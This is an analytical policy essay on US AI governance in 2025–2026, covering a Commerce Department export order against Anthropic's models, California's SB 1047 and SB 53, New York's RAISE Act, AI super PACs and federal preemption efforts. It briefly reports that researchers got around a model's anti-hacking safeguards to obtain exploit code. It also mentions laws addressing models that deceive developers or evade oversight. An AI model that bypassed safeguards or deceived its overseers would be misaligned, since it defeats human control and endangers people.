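Ten days later the government took far more forceful action. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, had fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

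On the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those it employed. To make sure it complied, Anthropic suspended access for every customer, as announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

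On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after Anthropic switched it off.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, with which it can tell a single company privately that an export needs a licence. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes several things that were new about this one:

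- The department appeared to treat the model itself as a controlled technology, where earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights or source code.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't have that power already.
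- One of its two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Trump's disclaimer of mandatory licensing did not prevent the department from acting, because it limited only what one section of the June order authorised, and the department was relying on a different law.

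According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. But in Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

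Anthropic wanted its products back, but anyone who has the Amazon report can check these results by running the same tasks on the same models. If the results are right, the government took an American model away from American users over an ability that a Chinese model already had. The administration had spent 18 months warning against that kind of self-inflicted handicap. The order may also have slowed research directly, since Anthropic's non-citizen staff could not lawfully use the company's best models for two weeks.

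The rivalry with China can evidently justify restrictions as well as deregulation, depending on whether officials are thinking about the speed of American companies or about what foreigners might do with American models. They were thinking mostly about speed in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced the end of Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have controlled exports of model weights. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

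Just Security also points out that an administration unwilling to adopt broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders like this one. The department did not publish the letter or explain it at the time. Some observers suspected that it had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. Developers also could not know in advance which flaws would lead to a shutdown. Anthropic said that applying the standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

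A defender of the administration could reply that one 18-day emergency order burdens the industry less than permanent rules for every developer. That is plausible if such emergencies stay rare, but they are likely to become more common as models improve.

The episode also made voluntary cooperation with the government less clearly voluntary. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. On June 26 another developer had announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had shared their names with officials. Neither company was legally required to do this, but both had just seen the government force a leading model off the market.

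### The August framework and the stalled self-regulator

The June order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents, so it was unclear what would happen if a participating company's model did badly.

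The administration has also considered a more ambitious step, creating a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that make the most advanced models. Officials circulated a draft order to do so, according to two people who had seen it and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In such an organisation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel firms.

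This could answer part of the China-race argument, because the people writing the rules would know what slows development. It would also let the largest companies write rules for their smaller competitors. The brokers' regulator has power over firms because securities law requires most of them to join. Without a similar act of Congress, the new body would depend on its members' consent.

The draft stalled, and in September Trump rejected the companies' call for a slowdown. The binding duties written specifically for frontier developers therefore came from the states.

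## The China argument against state frontier safety laws

California and New York wrote these duties into three bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to amend it. Opponents of SB 1047 often mentioned China or American leadership, but usually only in a sentence or two. They wrote much more about liability, start-ups and open-source models, whose weights anyone can download.

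### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, and the Assembly passed it 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. It did not exempt companies with low revenue, so a start-up that raised enough money to train such a model would have had the same duties as Google.

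Many of the duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down completely. It also had to write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Comparable damage by a model acting with little human oversight also counted.

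If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and testing. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and data-centre operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

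The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led much of the campaign against the bill. Its partner Anjney Midha made the China-race argument without naming China. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that America faced "adversarial countries" that were not slowing down and that the bill amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". In August the firm's chief legal officer wrote to Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and that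 this was therefore the worst time for new burdens. But none of the seven main objections in the 14-page letter from a16z (2024) is about China. They concern start-ups, criminal penalties for false statements (which legislators later removed), civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models.

OpenAI (2024) named China once in its letter, to support its main argument that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". OpenAI had also cited Biden's executive order as evidence that Washington was already acting, but Trump revoked the order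 five months after the letter.

Business groups were vaguer about which country was the rival. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of trade groups, warned that "other countries" which might not follow the same rules could dominate AI. It added that the bill would hamper companies building the AI that could protect Californians from dangerous models made elsewhere. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security".

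Many of these opponents conflated two fears, that California would lose to other states and that America would lose to China. a16z warned of losing developers to "other states and countries", China among them, and argued that developers could avoid the bill's burdens by leaving California. If a company moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses tax revenue, but the United States keeps the company. The easier it was for developers to escape the bill by moving to Texas, the less the bill could have helped China.

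The more detailed objections did not depend on China. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that developers had no standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm. She mentioned American competitiveness once and never mentioned China. In a later letter, she and Representative Anna Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" (House Science Committee Democrats). They meant this as a reason to wait for better science, but it is also a reason to worry about companies that go ahead without it.

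Lofgren's other main objection, about open-source models, had some merit. Developers had to test for what other people might do to a model after release, and take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause a catastrophe. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards, so for a very capable model "reasonable care" might have meant not publishing at all. Midha argued that America and its allies needed open-source work to stay ahead of China.

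Some of the campaign's claims were wrong. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed dangers. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the text at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and explicitly did not require certainty. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the shutdown requirement applied only to models that the developers themselves controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

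Newsom's veto message never mentions China or any other foreign competitor. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He worried, too, about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public.

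He also rejected the argument for leaving the matter to Washington, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The China-race argument may still have influenced him, since he had heard it from several sides and a governor may not make all of his reasons public. But he didn't mention China, even though a politician who wanted to please the technology industry had a strong incentive to do so.

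### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law kept the 10^26 threshold but changed most of the obligations it triggered. The terms below come from the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
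| Developers covered | All that trained a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | All that trained a model above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a legal standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | No general ban; company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
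| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer may decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, but California can fine it for breaking its published plan. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from such use, by default every three months. They must also report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

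The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early draft would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Late amendments reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some reporting requirements to incidents that caused actual harm, according to a committee analysis. But the definition of a catastrophe became broader. The draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the first figure to 50.

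OpenAI made the China-race argument much more plainly in 2025 than it had in 2024. On August 11 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom and repeated the company's point from March that state laws bind American companies more than Chinese ones. He added that Chinese companies would benefit from rules that burdened their American rivals "with inconsistent standards". In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had encumbered California's aerospace industry.

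The comparison helps OpenAI less than it seems to. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while it made the spacecraft safer, and it still reached the Moon first.

Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He did not name SB 53 or ask the state to leave frontier models alone. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which by Lehane's account contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, the extra burden of a California law was only what it added to the code, and China could gain only from that addition. Lehane's letter is therefore a better argument for matching California's rules to the European and federal ones than for having fewer rules.

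Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later. The law gave OpenAI a small part of what Lehane had asked for. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Companies can't substitute the European code, and they must still publish the safety plan California requires.

#### Why the duties became lighter

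Most of the changes from SB 1047 to SB 53 address specific complaints from 2024. SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which had drawn objections about liability and vague wording, as well as Lofgren's point that nobody had reliable tests. It also dropped the shutdown requirement, which open-source developers had feared as a "kill switch", and its $500 million revenue threshold spared start-ups. The audits were removed as well, after a16z complained that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply.

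Newsom's stated reasons explain the changes less well. He had objected to regulating only the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and exempted smaller companies from most of its duties. The law is more consistent with his demand for evidence. Its opening findings cite a frontier AI report he had commissioned, and its reporting duties will produce some of the evidence he said was missing.

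The China-race argument is the weakest explanation for which provisions legislators changed. It is a reason to lighten any duty that takes up American developers' time, so it doesn't explain why legislators dropped some duties and kept others. They also dropped or weakened two provisions that would have been useful against China. SB 1047's checks on data-centre customers might have exposed Chinese companies that were renting American computers to train large models, and its security requirement would have made it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model. SB 53 has no customer checks, and its only security requirement is that large developers publish their practices and follow them.

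SB 53's 16 findings don't mention China either. The argument may still have made some legislators more willing to accept a lighter bill, particularly after DeepSeek released R1. But the argument was more prominent in 2025, when California passed SB 53, than in 2024.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. The original bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). It carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered.

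Hochul signed the bill on December 19, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This objection was to the bill's drafting and did not depend on what China did. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) judged that the changes "dampened considerably" the law's reach, but in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors celebrated a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

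Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It now closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and most of its requirements apply to large developers. They must publish their safety protocols and report a serious incident within 72 hours of identifying it, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Briefly's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can also write rules, so the duties could grow without another vote.

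New York copied California, which weakened the complaint that state laws would subject developers to 50 different sets of rules. A developer that already publishes a safety plan for California has most of what New York requires. The complaint would become serious for frontier developers if other states adopted different rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In 2026, Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. A super PAC called Leading the Future tried to defeat him. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.) Its main donors included a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured AI safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

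When Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, its leaders argued that state laws like RAISE would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. But some of its early advertisements attacked Bores over his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. The group may have chosen this message because it doubted that the China-race argument would persuade Democrats in Manhattan.

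They had reason to doubt that it would move voters elsewhere. In a Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% wanted it to put speed first. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* cites these figures in a reply to Trump's December order, and adds that there is little evidence so far of state laws slowing AI development. Some people might answer differently if a pollster told them that China would overtake the United States, but many would have to change their minds to reverse the result.

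The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, and $21.3 million of that (42%) went on supporting or opposing Bores in a single House primary, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of campaign records. In June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

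Leading the Future got the result it wanted, and other state legislators may now hesitate to sponsor a bill like RAISE. But we can learn little about the China-race argument from the defeat, because both sides spent money, voters had many other things to consider, and RAISE was already law.

The network was more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

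The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival of the super PACs, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans did badly across the country, and many of these candidates would probably have lost whether or not the AI industry backed them. Still, members of Congress who are deciding whether to override state laws will have noticed that the industry's money could not protect its allies in a bad year for their party.

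## The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress first voted on overriding state AI laws in the spring of 2025, before SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law. After Congress refused, the White House tried to reach the same result through courts, grants and federal agencies.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to a huge budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models or systems for ten years. It made exceptions for a few kinds of law, such as criminal laws and general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but not for frontier safety laws, and it included no federal safety rules to replace them. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

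The supporters chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 of the 100 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But each provision of a budget bill must be mainly about federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws is not. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to pause their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Maria Cantwell objected that the wording also endangered the $42 billion already in the broadband programme.

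Cruz defended the moratorium with the argument from his May hearing that light regulation had let America win the internet and that 50 sets of state rules would help China win AI. But seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for a technology that changes so fast.

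Marsha Blackburn was the decisive opponent. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later and moved to remove the provision entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to strip the moratorium once it was clear he had lost. Still, its supporters had evidently failed to find 50 votes, though their party held 53 Senate seats.

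### The defence bill

In November 2025 Republicans tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Like most bills, it needs 60 votes in the Senate, but Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces. Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was looking for a way to attach it to the bill.

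Trump supported them on social media with the bluntest version of the China-race argument in any of these attempts. He demanded one federal standard and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", a line that reappears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For frontier safety laws, this warning could only be a forecast, because SB 53 would not take effect until January and Governor Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

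Republican leaders left language to override state AI laws out of the defence bill in early December, after objections from both parties. Within days Trump signed an executive order instead.

### The order of December 11, 2025

The order describes a race "with adversaries for supremacy" and says that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order never names China, but the fact sheet published with it does, in Trump's warning. The fact sheet also says American companies should not face restrictions "that their international competitors do not face". This last point is the fourth premise of the China-race argument, that the rules bind only one side.

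Yet the only state law the White House named in the order was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which has little to do with frontier models. The order objects that such laws may force AI models to produce false results.

An executive order can't override a state law, so this one directed several officials and agencies to find other means. Some had to act within 30 or 90 days.

#### The litigation task force and Colorado's law

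The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggested arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, but left the task force free to use other arguments. The Justice Department created the task force in a memo dated January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), one day before the deadline.

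The federal government made its first move in court in April, in a case that Elon Musk's company xAI had started. xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over the law named in the order, which the state had passed in 2024. The law required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket, xAI made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

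The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. When Axios asked whether the task force was behind the move, the department did not say (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It argued mainly that Colorado was itself requiring discrimination, because companies would have to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, while the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

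Arguing equal protection gave the Justice Department a procedural advantage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government the right to join such a case if the Attorney General certifies that it is important to the public. The judge let the department join the same day. But a victory on this ground would not affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't concern discrimination. The task force has not yet tested the two theories that might threaten those laws, interstate commerce and preemption.

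Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said in the Justice Department (2026) announcement that to succeed in the "AI race" the United States has to clear away obstacles to developing and adopting AI. The link to China is weak here, because a Chinese company selling hiring software in Colorado would have had the same duties as an American one, and neither would have had to change how it trained a frontier model. Shumate's remark fits Brad Smith's version of the race better, since a bank that fears a lawsuit may be slower to adopt AI.

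On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed to. Legislators were expected to amend or replace the law before it took effect, so neither side wanted to spend money arguing about the old text. xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado finishes the rules implementing the law. Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court decides that request. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

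Colorado replaced the law on May 14. The new compliance date is January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new version as focused less on the technology and more on its results. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). By mid-November, xAI had not asked for its injunction and the court had not ruled on any of the constitutional claims. Unless something changes in December, the new law will take effect on January 1 while the attorney general is still barred from enforcing it.

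This is the closest the order has come to stopping a state law, but the order may have contributed little to the outcome. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and in August 2025 Colorado had already postponed it from February to June 2026. xAI could have sued without federal help. The federal intervention probably added to the pressure on legislators who were already inclined to back away from the law.

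#### California

California's SB 53 is the more important frontier safety law, but there is no sign that the federal government had sued the state over it or any other AI law by early December 2026.

xAI did sue California, in December 2025, over a law known as AB 2013 that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The court refused to block the law, and by April the dispute had reached the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. That case could matter to SB 53 in the end. If judges decided that forcing a developer to describe its training data violates the Constitution, lawyers would surely try the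 same argument against forcing it to publish a safety plan.

#### The list of onerous laws

The Secretary of Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws identifying "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the evaluation had to identify laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws, so the department could have included them in the second category.

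The list had not appeared by April 24, six weeks after the deadline, and there has been no sign of it since. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) points out that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive a court challenge. Listing laws also creates a political problem, which the order avoids by naming only Colorado. Republican states have passed AI laws too, and the department would have to either call some of them onerous or explain why they were acceptable.

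Its absence matters more than that of most late government reports, because two of the order's other tools depend on it.

#### Broadband grants

The order revived Cruz's idea of using broadband money, this time with funds that Congress had already approved. States had planned to spend part of the $42 billion programme on things other than building networks, such as mapping coverage and making internet access affordable. Up to $21 billion was at stake, an average of roughly $400 million per state. The order required the Commerce Department to issue a notice making states with laws on its list ineligible for this money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

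That last phrase reflects a legal difficulty. Conditions on federal grants must relate to the grant's purpose, and a law about AI safety plans has no obvious connection to rural broadband. This is probably why the order also directed the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the broadband programme.

The notice was due in March. In April Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, expected to have a plan for the money within two months, and in June the official in charge of the programme promised guidance "this summer". Neither the guidance nor the notice had appeared by September 29, when Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that a group of senators, including two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was demanding it. The delay has held up money for every state, including those with no AI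 law that anyone considers onerous.

Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state could qualify by not passing a conflicting AI law, or by promising not to enforce one while it received the money. As of June, ABC News had found no indication from the White House that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law.

#### The two commissions

The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard might have displaced much of two frontier safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list, so without the list the FCC had no deadline. The FCC would also have needed authority for the standard under communications laws, none of which clearly covers how a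 company trains or tests a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on July 1, nearly four months late. It argued that a company violates the federal ban on deceiving consumers if it secretly distorts its AI's answers to serve an aim that users don't know about. If a state law requires that distortion, a company can't obey both laws. In that case, it said, the federal law prevails and the state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict (FTC, 2026). The FTC's example was Colorado's law, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier.

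According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives. A company could therefore avoid deceiving anyone, and so remove the conflict between the two laws, by telling users that it adjusts its system's answers to comply with Colorado law.

The statement would not bind judges either, since it only explains how the FTC reads an existing statute. It might still frighten companies. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer who follows the subject, told Stateline that it raises the possibility of deceptive-practice claims against them. Stateline asked the FTC which state laws it thought violated federal law and got no answer. A frontier safety law seems to fall outside this theory, because publishing a safety plan doesn't change a model's answers.

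#### The effect on state legislators

Outside the order, White House staff have also contacted legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the staff disliked, according to Axios. This may have been more effective than all the formal tools, because it needs no legal authority and leaves no decision for a court to review. But it can only prevent or weaken new laws, and the bills it stopped are hard to count.

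The order seems to have deterred hardly anyone in Democratic states. Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring developers of large models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously in May, with Republican votes, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent," its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press when asked about Trump's threats.

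Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, yet the Illinois bill included an audit requirement that California had dropped. OpenAI may have expected the Illinois law to become a model for a national one, or may have thought the extra cost would be small. Either way, its 2025 warnings about China are poor evidence that it thought any further state law would endanger the American lead.

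### The White House framework of March 2026

The order also called for a recommendation that Congress pass a law preempting conflicting state AI laws. The recommendation was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The drafters could add other exemptions, but the order did not list catastrophic risk, so it did not protect frontier safety laws.

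The White House published the recommendation on March 20, 2026. The four-page document covered child safety, privacy, copyright and liability as well as preemption. The administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year, a deadline the law firm Proskauer (2026) called ambitious. Blackburn released a 291-page draft at about the same time. After the failures of 2025, the White House was trying to win votes by combining preemption with protections that many members of Congress wanted, especially for children. But each addition also gave someone a new reason to object, and Axios expected Republicans to struggle to put everything in one bill that Democrats would support.

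### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with two more members from each party, released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. It would probably block a state rule about testing a model before release, but allow one about using the same model to choose job applicants.

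Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal safety rules in exchange. The details are in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining:

- whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, and how the company decides this
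- how the company protects unpublished model weights
- how it responds to serious safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

The last item addresses loss of control. The draft's maximum penalty would be $1 million per day, whereas SB 53, the Californian law it would displace, allows $1 million per violation. A company that failed to meet its duties for a month could therefore face a much larger fine under the draft.

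Trahan's office listed some of the laws affected. AB 2013 and part of a second California law, on labelling AI-generated content, would be preempted. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with federal standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection. State attorneys general could enforce those standards, but states could no longer write stricter rules. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

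Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". His group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify blocking state laws.

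The three-year limit was meant to reassure such critics, since states would get their powers back unless Congress acted again. But Congress kept renewing the internet tax ban that Cruz admires and made it permanent in 2016, a discouraging precedent for the critics.

The bill's sponsors said little about China when arguing for it. Obernolte wanted the United States to continue "to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted it "to set the global standard". She also talked about threats to national security, safety and jobs. Trahan needed Democratic votes, and a warning that China would easily catch up was unlikely to win many.

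On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on the most capable models. It would set a ceiling on state rules for transparency, audits and incident reporting, the three areas that contain most of what the frontier safety laws do. Although the bill is narrower than the June draft, it would remove nearly as many state duties for frontier developers and leave states nearly as restricted on the questions that matter to people who worry about loss of control.

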